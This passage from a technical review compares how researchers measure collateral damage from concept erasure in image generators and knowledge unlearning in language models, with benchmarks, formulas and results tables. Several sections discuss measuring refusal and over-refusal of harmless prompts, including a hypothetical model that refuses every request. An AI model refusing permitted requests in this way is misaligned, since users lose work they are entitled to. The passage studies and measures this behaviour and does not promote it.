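Some of the disagreement comes from how studies define refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an evasive reply with no substance as a refusal but classes a request for clarification as ambiguous. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses a vote of three judge models to sort answers into five classes, from full compliance to no response. Its main test counted "no response" as a refusal, but a follow-up test did not. In that follow-up, most refusals by Anthropic's models came from a filter in the company's service and never reached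 the judges, so a study that looked only at written answers would have missed them.

Image services signal refusal in different ways, so *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of image requests, counts an error message as a refusal for Google's Imagen 3 and a blacked-out picture as a refusal for FLUX1.1 Pro. For harmful prompts, it also reports a safe response rate, which counts both refusals and pictures that at least two of three vision-language models classify as harmless. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for example, refused 1.5 percent of the prompts about unethical or unsafe acts but gave a safe response to 41.7 percent, so the refusal rate alone makes it look more dangerous than it is.

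Neither the safe response rate on harmful prompts nor the refusal rate on harmless ones depends on whether the user got the requested picture. A model that drew a brick wall for every prompt would have a perfect safe response rate and a refusal rate of zero.

### Measures designed for collateral damage

EraseBench, the benchmark by Amara and colleagues, combines removal and preservation in one score. It uses CLIP to compute three accuracies. Efficacy (E) is accuracy on the erased concept, such as "cat". Generality (G) is accuracy on its synonyms, such as "kitten", and sensitivity (S) is accuracy on neighbours, such as "tiger". Despite their names, efficacy and generality should be low after erasure, and only sensitivity should be high. The benchmark's published scores match this harmonic mean:

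HM = 3 / (1/(100 − E) + 1/(100 − G) + 1/S)

A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its parts is. The black-square model has E, G and S all equal to 0, which makes the three parts of its score 100, 100 and 0. Their harmonic mean is 0, while their ordinary average is 67.

However, two of the three parts of the combined score reward forgetting. Suppose the original model's sensitivity is 85. A method that removes the concept and its synonyms completely but cuts sensitivity to 50 scores 75. Another that keeps sensitivity at 85 but leaves E at 30 and G at 40 scores 70. The first method scores higher even though it caused all the collateral damage, so sensitivity needs to be checked separately to assess harm to neighbouring concepts.

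*PreUnlearn* defines a collateral damage ratio from perplexities:

ρ = log(PPL_e after / PPL_e before) / log(PPL_f after / PPL_f before)

The subscript f stands for the forget set and e for any other text. A value near 0 means that unlearning barely changed perplexity on the other text, 1 means that perplexity rose by the same factor on both, and a value above 1 means that it rose more on the other text than on the forget set. If perplexity rises eightfold on the forget set and twofold on neighbouring text, ρ is log 2 / log 8, or one third. Millionfold and hundredfold rises also give one third, so the ratio doesn't show how large the damage is. It also becomes unstable when the model has forgotten almost nothing, because the denominator is then close to zero.

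Ling and colleagues instead measure the gap between ordinary and forget-adjacent accuracy:

Δ_adj = U_ret − U_adj

U_ret is accuracy on ordinary harmless questions. U_adj is accuracy on harmless questions after researchers add context from the forbidden subject that doesn't change the correct answer. For the model unlearned with RMU, the gap between the two was 27.0 points in the test described earlier, which puts a hazardous example before each question. The gap was 4.9 points when the researchers inserted related material into the question and 6.4 when they began the prompt with a short cue, so a gap is hard to interpret without knowing how they built the context. In the short-cue test, they ask each question once after a harmless cue and once after a cue close to the forbidden subject, which helps to separate damage from distraction.

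Ataee and Triantafillou subtract the relative accuracy drop on neighbouring subjects from the drop on forbidden ones. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the gap is 48.4 − 27.9 = 20.5 points, meaning the forbidden subjects lost more accuracy. They also tried to measure selectivity inside the network by calculating how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the model's predictions to each weight. Across 12 methods, this measure barely correlated with the accuracy gap (−0.13), so it can't yet replace testing the model with questions.

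### Three imaginary models

Suppose three models never produce X. The first refuses every request, with a black square or a polite apology. The second never refuses, but it has lost only the neighbouring concepts, so it draws the wrong thing or answers wrongly when asked about them. The third still has every concept, but all its output is slightly worse.

| Measure | Refuses everything | Has lost only the neighbours | Slightly worse everywhere |
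|---|---|---|---|
| FID, everyday captions | Detects it | Misses it | May miss it |
| CLIP score, everyday captions | Detects it | Misses it | Small drop |
| Classifier accuracy, neighbours | Detects it | Detects it | Mostly misses it |
| Question-answering score, everyday captions | Detects it | Misses it | Small drop |
| Human comparison with the original, everyday captions | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it, with enough raters |
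| EraseBench harmonic mean | Detects it (0) | Detects it (near 0) | Small drop |
| MMLU | Detects it if the model must write its answers | Small drop (60 to 58.8) | Small drop |
| Perplexity ratio, ordinary text | May miss it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Judge score, neighbouring questions | Detects it | Detects it | Small drop |
| Refusal rate, harmless prompts | Detects it (100%) | Misses it | Misses it |
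| PreUnlearn's ratio, neighbouring text | May miss it | Detects it (near 1 or above) | Misses it (near 0) |
| Ordinary accuracy minus forget-adjacent accuracy | Misses it (0 − 0 = 0) | May miss it | Misses it |

No single measure clearly detects all three kinds of damage. Perplexity may not reveal that a model refuses everything, because the researcher supplies the text and the model never has to answer a request. The accuracy gap may not reveal the loss of neighbouring concepts, because the questions can be about something else. An MMLU score can't distinguish a model that has lost one subject from one that has become slightly worse at all of them, because the score could fall from 60 to 58.8 in either case.

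For both images and text, two well-chosen measures cover most of the cases in the table. For images, these are classifier accuracy on neighbouring concepts and human comparisons of images generated from everyday captions. For text, a judge score on neighbouring questions detects the first two models, and the perplexity ratio on ordinary text detects the third.

### What counts as near

Image researchers usually define a neighbour as something the model should still be able to draw. EraseBench covers four relationships: objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, members of the same category (goldfish and guppies), and things that people name together (the sun and the moon). Wei and colleagues ask ChatGPT for the five most similar concepts. Moon and colleagues take the 100 words that CLIP places closest to the erased concept. For Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, these include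 "banana" and "lemon", which a person thinking only of other cartoon characters might have missed. After erasure with ESD, a requested banana appeared in 2 of 10 pictures, down from 8.

Many image studies don't test neighbouring concepts. Wei and colleagues surveyed nine papers that proposed erasure methods and found that none had tested them, although Moon and colleagues give the MACE paper partial credit for doing so. Four of the 11 benchmarks in Wei and colleagues' survey do test them.

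In text, "near" has more meanings. It can mean close in subject, as with the three exam subjects that Ataee and Triantafillou chose, or close in vocabulary. Ko and colleagues build questions from key words in the forget set, so a forbidden instruction to mix two chemicals might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. In Ling and colleagues' test, the context around the question is close to the forbidden subject, but the question itself may only ask which pigment makes plants green. Over-refusal tests such as XSTest use harmless prompts with alarming wording. Xu and colleagues measure distance in the model's internal representations, and found that answers to closer examples changed more after unlearning. Two papers that both report damage "near" the forbidden topic may therefore have tested quite different abilities.

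Choosing neighbours in advance also assumes that the damage stays close to the target. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) criticise this assumption and point out that the networks researchers use to measure similarity have their own biases. They propose erasing each concept in a fixed set in turn and, after each erasure, generating pictures of all the others. *PreUnlearn* does something similar for text, with 100 forget sets drawn from ten topics.

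Ko and colleagues train a second language model to search for damage, rewarding it for writing valid questions on any topic that the unlearned model answers badly. The search can find losses that nobody would have thought to test for, but it can't show how common they are because it keeps only the questions that the unlearned model fails.

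## Experiments that erase a concept from an image model

Most concept-erasure experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a close relative, and many of the methods they test descend from Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) presented ESD as an alternative to retraining that needs much less computation, since it requires only the name of the concept and 1,000 short training steps. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 had filtered explicit images out of its training data, an effort that took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 prompts prone to producing inappropriate pictures, version 2.0 still drew exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Users also complained that the filtering had made the pictures worse.

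### How ESD works

ESD aims to make a picture less likely the more it looks like the forbidden concept c:

P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c | x)^η

Here θ* stands for the original model's weights, θ for the edited ones, and P(c | x) for the probability that picture x shows c. The developer chooses η, the erasure strength. A diffusion model never computes these probabilities, but its noise estimates are closely related to the gradients of their logarithms. With Bayes' rule, the formula becomes a target for the edited model's noise estimate:

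target = ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η[ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

The first term is the original model's estimate without a prompt. The bracketed term is the change that the prompt c makes to that estimate. Image generators normally add a multiple of this change to make the picture follow the prompt more closely, but ESD subtracts it.

In each training step, the model being edited draws part of a picture of c. The program gives the unfinished picture to a frozen copy of the original model twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two estimates into the target. It then adjusts the edited model's weights to reduce

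‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − target‖²

Suppose the frozen copy estimates the noise at one point in the picture as 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The target is then 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 if η is 1, and 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 if η is 2. After training, the words "Van Gogh" push the picture away from the painter's style.

Unlike gradient ascent, ESD has a loss with a lower bound, which the model reaches when it matches the target. But the loss covers only prompts for c, so λ in the general objective is zero and nothing protects the model's response to "Monet". *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring related concepts.

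The damage also depends on which weights the developer edits. The ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt acts on the picture. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh's style, other artists' styles mostly survived. ESD-u changes the other layers, and it also removed traces of Van Gogh from many other artists' styles. The researchers recommend ESD-u for nudity, where the broad effect is intended because a model can draw nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

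### The other methods

Later methods differ in which weights they change and how:

- UCE changes the cross-attention weights in a single least-squares calculation, as *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes, so that the forbidden word leads to something else.
- MACE trains a small add-on to the weights for each concept, using masks that mark where the concept appears in a picture, and then merges the add-ons.
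- Receler adds small modules to the network and trains them to suppress the concept, with a penalty meant to confine the change to the part of the picture where it would appear.
- AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against prompts chosen to bring the concept back, with a penalty for changes on a retain set.
- SalUn looks for the weights most involved in the concept and retrains those to forget it.
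- EraseDiff trains the network to estimate the noise wrongly on pictures of the concept while trying to keep its estimates right on other pictures.

Receler and AdvUnlearn both build on ESD, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025).

### EraseBench: what happens to the neighbours

For EraseBench, Amara and colleagues collected more than 100 concepts with the help of language models and removed those that image models struggled to draw. Each concept had over ten prompts, from short to elaborate, and the researchers generated ten pictures per prompt. They erased 10 objects to see how this affected similar-looking things, 15 artists to see the effect on similar styles, 8 concepts to see the effect on members of the same category, and 10 to see the effect on things that people name together. All the results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

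The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept, in percent. Lower is better in the first column, and higher is better in the other three.

| Model | Erased object | Similar-looking objects | Similar artists | Things named together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
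| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

Four of the methods did nearly the same damage to similar-looking objects, although they removed the erased object to different degrees. Receler left the erased object recognisable a third as often as ESD did, with almost no extra damage to similar-looking objects. The methods differed much more on artists. Receler cut recognition of similar artists from 69.0 to 22.8 percent. In one of the paper's examples, erasing Degas visibly changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt. Receler also cut recognition of members of the same category, such as guppies when goldfish were erased, from 92.1 to 36.7 percent.

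UCE preserved similar-looking objects partly by erasing less. When the prompt used a synonym for the erased object, CLIP still recognised the object in 68.3 percent of pictures. Weaker erasure is a less convincing explanation for UCE's results on artists. UCE and MACE left the erased artist recognisable about equally often, in 21.1 and 20.2 percent of pictures, yet UCE preserved more of the neighbouring artists. However, MACE was better at removing the artist when the prompt used different wording.

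A neighbouring concept can remain recognisable but be badly drawn. Amara and colleagues also used an automatic score for visible flaws, where higher means cleaner. After "cat" was erased, the score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, slightly below MACE (73.5) and AdvUnlearn (74.6). The flaws included misplaced body parts, cropped animals and a general loss of sharpness. UCE's tigers are usually still recognisable, but they may be too flawed to use.

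Erasing several related words together helped somewhat. For similar-looking objects, the average score for flaws was 71.9 after erasing one concept and 78.3 after erasing it along with its synonyms. Erasing it along with unrelated concepts gave 71.4, so the benefit seems to depend on the added words being related.

### "Erasure or Erosion?": nudity removal and ordinary prompts

EraseBench mostly tests concepts close to the erased one. Komaei Koma and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 methods or variants, then tested the resulting models on ordinary abilities, such as putting the right colour on the right object. One of their tests, T2I-CompBench++, scores pictures in eight categories, including colour, texture, number and the positions of objects. GenEval tests similar abilities with simpler prompts.

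They also tested the permitted requests closest to the forbidden ones. They took 200 prompts that made the original model draw nudity and had ChatGPT rewrite each one to remove the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man". A question-answering model then scored how well the new pictures matched the rewritten prompts. The table includes two other erasure methods, SPM and ACE, because they stayed close to the original model on the first two tests.

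| Model | Nudity prompts blocked | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval | Neutralised prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.321 | 0.459 | 0.273 | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0% | 0.322 | 0.463 | 0.265 | 18.04 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 0.466 | 0.233 | 18.34 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.440 | 0.268 | 18.24 |
| Receler | 95.0% | 0.299 | 0.439 | 0.262 | 18.18 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.287 | 0.408 | 0.248 | 17.96 |
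| MACE | 89.5% | 0.267 | 0.386 | 0.173 | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.203 | 0.412 | 0.097 | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.070 | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 73.11 |

AdvUnlearn's FID of 18.48 is close to the original model's 17.87, so a developer who checked only FID would probably miss the 64.5 percent fall in its score on neutralised prompts. A variant of another method, ResAlign, also blocked every nudity prompt and had almost the same FID, 18.49, but its score on neutralised prompts fell by only 11.4 percent.

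A simple test of drawing ability would also have missed much of the damage. On GenEval prompts for a single object, AdvUnlearn scored 0.931, slightly above the original model's 0.925, but on prompts for two objects it scored 0.199, compared with the original's 0.351.

Across all 17 methods, the average T2I-CompBench++ score fell by 41 percent for object positions, 29 percent for colour, 26 percent for texture and 10 percent for shape. The figure for positions calls for some caution because the original model scored only 0.117 in that category, so even a small drop is a large percentage.

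EraseDiff scored poorly in every column. Even on prompts for a single object it scored only 0.056, and it tended to place a generic figure in the middle of the picture regardless of the prompt. Scissorhands also blocked all the nudity prompts and had the same overall GenEval score, 0.016.

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that effective removal consistently damages the ability to combine objects and attributes. The results at the extremes fit this conclusion better than those in between. Every method that blocked all 200 prompts lost at least 11 percent on the neutralised ones. However, UCE blocked more nudity than MACE but lost 1.8 percent on neutralised prompts, compared with 36.6 percent for MACE.

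However, UCE's apparent success may partly reflect the choice of prompts. For the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB), Moon and colleagues wrote their own prompts for three kinds of unsafe content, including violence, and tested Stable Diffusion 1.5. UCE did little damage on that test because it had little effect overall. It lowered the share of pictures containing the unsafe content only from 64.7 percent to 60.3 percent.

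### Attributes that move to other objects

Erasing one object can also change another object in the same picture. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", where "bench" is the erased concept, and checked whether the permitted object had taken on the erased object's attribute, in this case whether the bird looked wooden. CLIP detected this in 35 percent of pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and after erasure in from 52 percent with UCE to 61 percent with SPM.

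The model's attention maps, which show how much weight each word gets in each part of the picture, suggest how this happens. Before "bench" was erased, the word "wooden" acted mainly on the bench. Afterwards it acted on the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. Some of this may be hard to avoid, because without the bench, the bird is the only named object that "wooden" can describe. A user who asked for a bird and a bench would still be right to call the wooden bird a mistake.

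The main part of the study covers 79 everyday objects, each with 64 prompts that combine sizes, colours and materials. Each model drew four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 in total. For concepts that the model should have kept, CLIP's recognition fell from 92 percent to 67 percent with UCE and to between 53 and 58 percent with the other five methods. The losses were larger for concepts closer to the erased one. For example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were similar.

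These losses are much larger than those in EMMA, the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, which uses the same 79 objects. In EMMA, the original model scored 94.4 percent on randomly chosen objects, and the model edited with UCE scored 93.4 percent. The wording of the prompts may explain much of the gap. EMMA uses simple prompts such as "an image of a bus", while Saha and colleagues use more detailed ones, such as a request for a small red wooden bus. The original model scored above 90 percent on both kinds of prompt, so edited models may fail first on detailed requests. Some of the difference could also come from the different recognition programs used in the two studies.

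### Does similarity predict the damage?

EMMA compares neighbouring concepts with randomly chosen concepts from the same domain. It covers 206 concepts across objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and company logos. The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures in which a classifier found the requested concept.

| Model | Random objects | Similar objects | Random art styles | Similar art styles |
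|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.4% | 94.5% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| ESD | 87.8% | 74.6% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| UCE | 93.4% | 86.0% | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| MACE | 91.6% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 58.1% |

Similar concepts were damaged more than random ones in every row after the first. But with art styles, ESD and UCE also did heavy damage to styles chosen at random. MACE was clearly the best of the three on art styles, whereas UCE did best in EraseBench, which tests individual artists. The method that does the least damage for one kind of concept may therefore not do so for another.

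A few results showed gains instead of losses. The rate for randomly chosen celebrities rose from 78.7 to 89.9 percent after MACE erased another celebrity. An average over many kinds of concept could therefore hide losses, because gains would offset them.

Benitez Pereira and colleagues asked whether a developer can use similarity to predict which concepts erasure will damage. Their study, I-CARE, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three sets of 100 concepts: well-known people, dog breeds and scenes. They erased each concept separately with three methods: UCE; SPARE, which trains the model to imitate a chosen substitute; and MUNBa, which treats forgetting and retaining as two sides in a negotiation. This produced 900 edited models and 360,000 pictures.

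They measured similarity in four ways, using the concepts' names, pictures of them, the model's internal activity and a list of shared attributes. No measure predicted the damage well across all three sets and all three methods. In one of the better cases, for scenes with SPARE, the correlation had an absolute value of only 0.28, so similarity accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in damage between pairs.

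Erasing scenes with SPARE was also a partial exception. In 56 of 100 erasures, the scene most similar to the erased one was among the five worst affected, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Results for people and dog breeds were less predictable, and results with MUNBa were barely better than chance.

These findings are compatible with EMMA's. Erasure can damage neighbours as a group more than other concepts even if similarity is a weak predictor of which neighbour it will damage most. The concepts in each I-CARE set are also all of the same kind, so similarity varies less than it would in a set that included both dogs and waterfalls, which makes a strong correlation harder to find. Developers therefore have reason to test many neighbours, because the three or four most obvious ones may not include the worst affected.

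I-CARE also found that erasing some concepts does more damage than erasing others. With UCE, erasing a sheepdog or cattle dog did the most harm to other breeds, and erasing a spitz did the least. When SPARE erased one person, the damage to pictures of other people seemed greater the more famous they were, but this result is shaky because it relies on a measure that directly compares the structure of pictures made before and after erasure. In the sets of people and scenes, the researchers had mistakenly used different random seeds for the two groups of pictures, so the pictures would have differed even without any erasure.

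Erasure can also change who appears in a picture when the prompt doesn't specify it. Wei and colleagues compared pictures of "a person" with pictures of "a man" and "a woman". After erasure with ESD, the pictures of "a person" shifted further towards those of "a man" in all five domains, and the bias score rose from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014. Wei and colleagues also report that ESD increased the bias towards white people, but their published CLIP scores show that bias shrinking or staying the same. All the differences are small.

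### Does stronger erasure do more damage?

Developers of methods like ESD can choose how strongly to suppress a concept. In *Bi-Erasing*, Chen, Wang and Li (2025) varied ESD's strength, η. As η rose, the model produced the forbidden content less often, but FID worsened sharply once η passed 1.0. In the numerical example above, raising η from 1 to 2 moved the target from −0.1 to −0.4, further from anything the original model would estimate for that picture. Chen, Wang and Li argue that strong suppression pushes the drawing process away from natural-looking images.

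They also tried pushing the model away from unsafe pictures while pulling it towards safe ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the push alone cut the rate of nudity from 0.91 to 0.48 but worsened FID from 14.75 to 15.87. Adding the pull improved FID to 15.48 but weakened the removal, with the rate of nudity at 0.57.

The same trade-off holds more loosely across different methods. HUB tested seven methods on 33 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the table gives its averages. Three of the methods are new to this discussion of strength. AC trains the model to draw a chosen alternative to the concept, SLD steers each picture away from the concept without changing the weights, and Selective Amnesia (SA) adapts a technique for learning one task after another.

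| Model | Pictures that still show the erased concept | Pictures that show the requested neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 59.2% |
| AC | 30.1% | 52.8% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% |
| SLD | 22.8% | 50.2% |
| SA | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% |

The three methods that removed the least also preserved the most. But Receler both removed more and preserved more than MACE, ESD and SA, so the extra damage those three did wasn't necessary for stronger removal. SA also took more than 476 hours of GPU time, while the others took about two hours or less. No method was best on every test in HUB. UCE had the best average rank across the tests, though it came sixth of seven for removal.

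When the erased concept was a celebrity, UCE and MACE removed it almost completely, leaving it in 0.1 and 0.2 percent of pictures. The neighbouring concept, when requested, still appeared in 37.1 percent of pictures with UCE and 24.1 percent with MACE, compared with 48.2 percent for the original model. This is the cleanest comparison in the benchmark, because weaker removal cannot explain why one method preserved neighbours better than the other.

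An erasure method can damage other concepts without removing the one it targets. In EMMA, Wei and colleagues applied a method called Forget-Me-Not to Stable Diffusion 2.1. When prompts named an erased object, the model left it out of only 5.8 percent of pictures, compared with 7.3 percent before the edit. When prompts named randomly chosen objects, those objects appeared in 75.0 percent of pictures, down from 92.9 percent.

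### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two mechanisms by which a model can stop painting like Van Gogh. They are avoidance, where the model still has the ability but no longer uses it when a prompt contains his name, and destruction, where the model has lost the ability.

The researchers compared seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles. When a prompt named the erased concept, every edited model produced it in less than 5 percent of images, so they would all pass an ordinary test. In place of the erased concept, models edited by gradient ascent tended to produce one particular nearby substitute. ESD models produced a variety of things, much as they would with no prompt, as one would expect from ESD's formula.

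The paper also tested for leftover knowledge. In the most revealing of its tests, the concept came back in 71.2 percent of UCE's pictures, 65.9 percent of ESD-x's and 31.8 percent of ESD-u's, but in only 0.6 percent of those from gradient ascent. The other side of the bargain is the effect on unrelated concepts:

| Method | Pictures in which the requested unrelated concept was recognised |
|---|---|
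| UCE | 75.0% |
| RECE | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 52.2% |

Avoidance spares other concepts but leaves much of the forbidden one in the weights, while destruction removes more of it but also damages other abilities. However, Lu and colleagues found that STEREO and task vectors looked like destruction in some tests and like avoidance in others. The study covered only 13 concepts, so the exact figures may shift in a larger one.

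Which drawback matters more depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add other safeguards, so it may reasonably accept avoidance. A developer who publishes the weights has less control over how people use the model. Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as suitable for that situation because it changes the weights instead of adding a filter that users can switch off. The amount of knowledge that Lu and colleagues found in ESD models weakens this claim.

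The paper also raises the question of whether a model should still be able to imitate Edvard Munch after a developer erases Van Gogh. No measurement can settle this, because the answer depends on the purpose of the erasure. Losing Munch is collateral damage if the aim is to protect one painter's style, but it might be welcome if the aim is to remove every close imitation.

### Newer image models

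None of the benchmarks above tested SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX, which are newer than the models in these experiments. Saha and colleagues found similar results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, which is some evidence that the damage isn't limited to one release, but these three versions are closely related.

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 instead use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and a technique called flow matching. A flow-matching model learns the direction in which to move from noise towards a picture, rather than estimating the noise. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found the published version of ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an adapted version of the ESD loss that applies the same subtraction to the predicted direction.

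*FlowErase-RL* (2026) is one of the few papers to compare erasure methods on a newer model, FLUX.1 Schnell. It compares an adapted version of ESD with EraseAnything, which trains small add-ons for FLUX, and DVE, which corrects the image generation process without training. The paper's own method, also called FlowErase-RL, has the model generate pictures and rewards it for leaving out the forbidden concept and for drawing other things well.

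| Model | Erased object still drawn | Permitted objects drawn | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 Schnell | Not reported | Not reported | 43.55 |
| Adapted ESD | 54.8% | 55.4% | 46.66 |
| EraseAnything | 79.0% | 71.7% | 43.14 |
| DVE | 3.8% | 19.4% | 23.68 |
| FlowErase-RL | 0.8% | 98.1% | 46.09 |

The adapted ESD generated the erased object about as often as the permitted ones, so it was hardly selective. DVE removed the erased object but also lost most of the permitted ones, yet it had by far the best FID. The warning about FID therefore applies to FLUX at least as strongly as to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

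FlowErase-RL's result is encouraging because it combines nearly complete removal with little apparent damage. But its developers ran the comparison, and they measured permitted objects in general, which is an easier test than measuring the concepts closest to the erased one. Without a figure for the original model, it is also hard to tell how much erasure lowered the other methods' scores.

The cause of the damage should carry over to newer models, because a training loss that covers only the forbidden concept leaves everything else unprotected in any kind of network. The amount of damage and the ranking of the methods may differ. Newer models may also lose abilities that older ones barely had. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored only 0.033 on GenEval's prompts about the positions of objects, so experiments on it provide little evidence about whether erasure would harm a model that places objects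 well.

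## Experiments that remove knowledge from a language model

Unlearning experiments on language models often target knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The developer wants the model to lose that knowledge but keep the rest of what it knows about biology and computing, so these experiments are a demanding test of whether a prohibition can be narrow.

### WMDP and RMU

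The usual benchmark for this task is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

A public list of truly dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, so the questions in WMDP cover knowledge that leads up to such facts, lies close to them or forms part of them. This amounts to a safety margin, because a model can do well at forgetting WMDP only by losing some knowledge that is not itself the hazard. Some of that knowledge has good uses, such as research on viral vectors, which also helps gene therapy. Li and colleagues mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, and wanted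 models to keep general biology. They still warn that unlearning inherently makes a model less capable, and that removing knowledge of computer security may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving approved researchers access to the original model.

The same paper introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which has become a standard method for comparison. RMU works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. At one chosen layer, it pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction and holds those for ordinary text where they were. Apart from constant factors, the loss is

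L_RMU(θ) = ‖h_θ(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h_θ(x_r) − h_0(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is text from the forget set, x_r is text from the retain set, h_θ is the activations of the model being trained, and h_0 is those of the original model. The program draws the random direction u once, at the start, and the developer chooses its length c and the weight α of the preservation term.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the original model represents a hazardous passage as (3, 1), and the random target c·u is (−6, 8). The first term starts at 9² + 7² = 130 and reaches zero when the activations reach the target, so RMU, unlike gradient ascent, has a point at which it can stop. But the later layers learned to produce sentences from activations like (3, 1), not (−6, 8), so the model may produce nonsense.

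The loss does not cover harmless text that resembles the hazardous text. Researchers usually take the retain set from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, most of which have little to do with viruses. The forget set may also be too broad. Ko and colleagues point out that its biology part comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and contains a lot of harmless material. RMU pushes the model's activations on that material towards the random target too.

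RMU works well by the usual measures. Ling and colleagues ran it ten times on Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023. Average accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.7 to 28.6 percent, close to chance, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1 to 56.5 percent.

### How far the damage spreads

*PreUnlearn* measures how damage changes with distance from the forget set. Each of its 100 forget sets contains 50 harmless Wikipedia passages on one of ten topics. The researchers unlearned each set separately, then measured perplexity on all ten topics. They tested two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three algorithms: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions.

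Under gradient ascent, Llama's average perplexity rose 5.20-fold on the forget sets, 3.80-fold on other passages from the same topic and 2.42-fold on the nine other, unrelated topics. The paper's collateral damage ratio compares these increases with the increase on the forget sets on a logarithmic scale. Calculated from these averages, it is about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for the others. Gradient ascent had no preservation term in this experiment, and adding one would probably reduce the damage.

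The damage decreased with distance for all six pairs of model and algorithm, but its size varied widely. On the forget sets, gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity by a factor of 12.85, whereas NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity by factors of only 1.05 to 1.65 on either model. At a factor of 1.05, the model had hardly forgotten anything and there was little damage to spread, so these results don't show that NPO and UNDIAL do less damage for the same amount of forgetting.

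To check that these rises meant lost knowledge, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and tested Llama on them before and after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 52.1 percent on the forget sets, from 57.9 to 54.3 percent on the same topic and from 59.0 to 56.2 percent on other topics. The drop on other topics was about a third of the intended drop on the forget sets, and nearly as large as the drop on the same topic. This is a poor trade-off because a model knows far more about everything else than about any one forget set.

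The researchers also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning took place. They described each pair of forget set and test set with 80 numbers, such as the length of the passages, the variety of their vocabulary and the distance between the two sets in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then trained a statistical model to predict the collateral damage ratio from these numbers. On a topic left out of its training, the model explained between 58 and 89 percent of the variation, depending on the language model and the algorithm. These are the best results from three kinds of statistical model, so the range is somewhat inflated.

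The distance between the two sets was the strongest single predictor, and damage fell as it grew. Long passages in the forget set also predicted more damage. A developer could use such predictions to pick the safer of two forget sets, or to decide which subjects need protection. It is less clear how reliably the predictions rank the riskiest cases first. For UNDIAL, the paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another. The paper also did not test RMU, which changes activations directly and may spread damage differently.

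### Searching for knowledge holes

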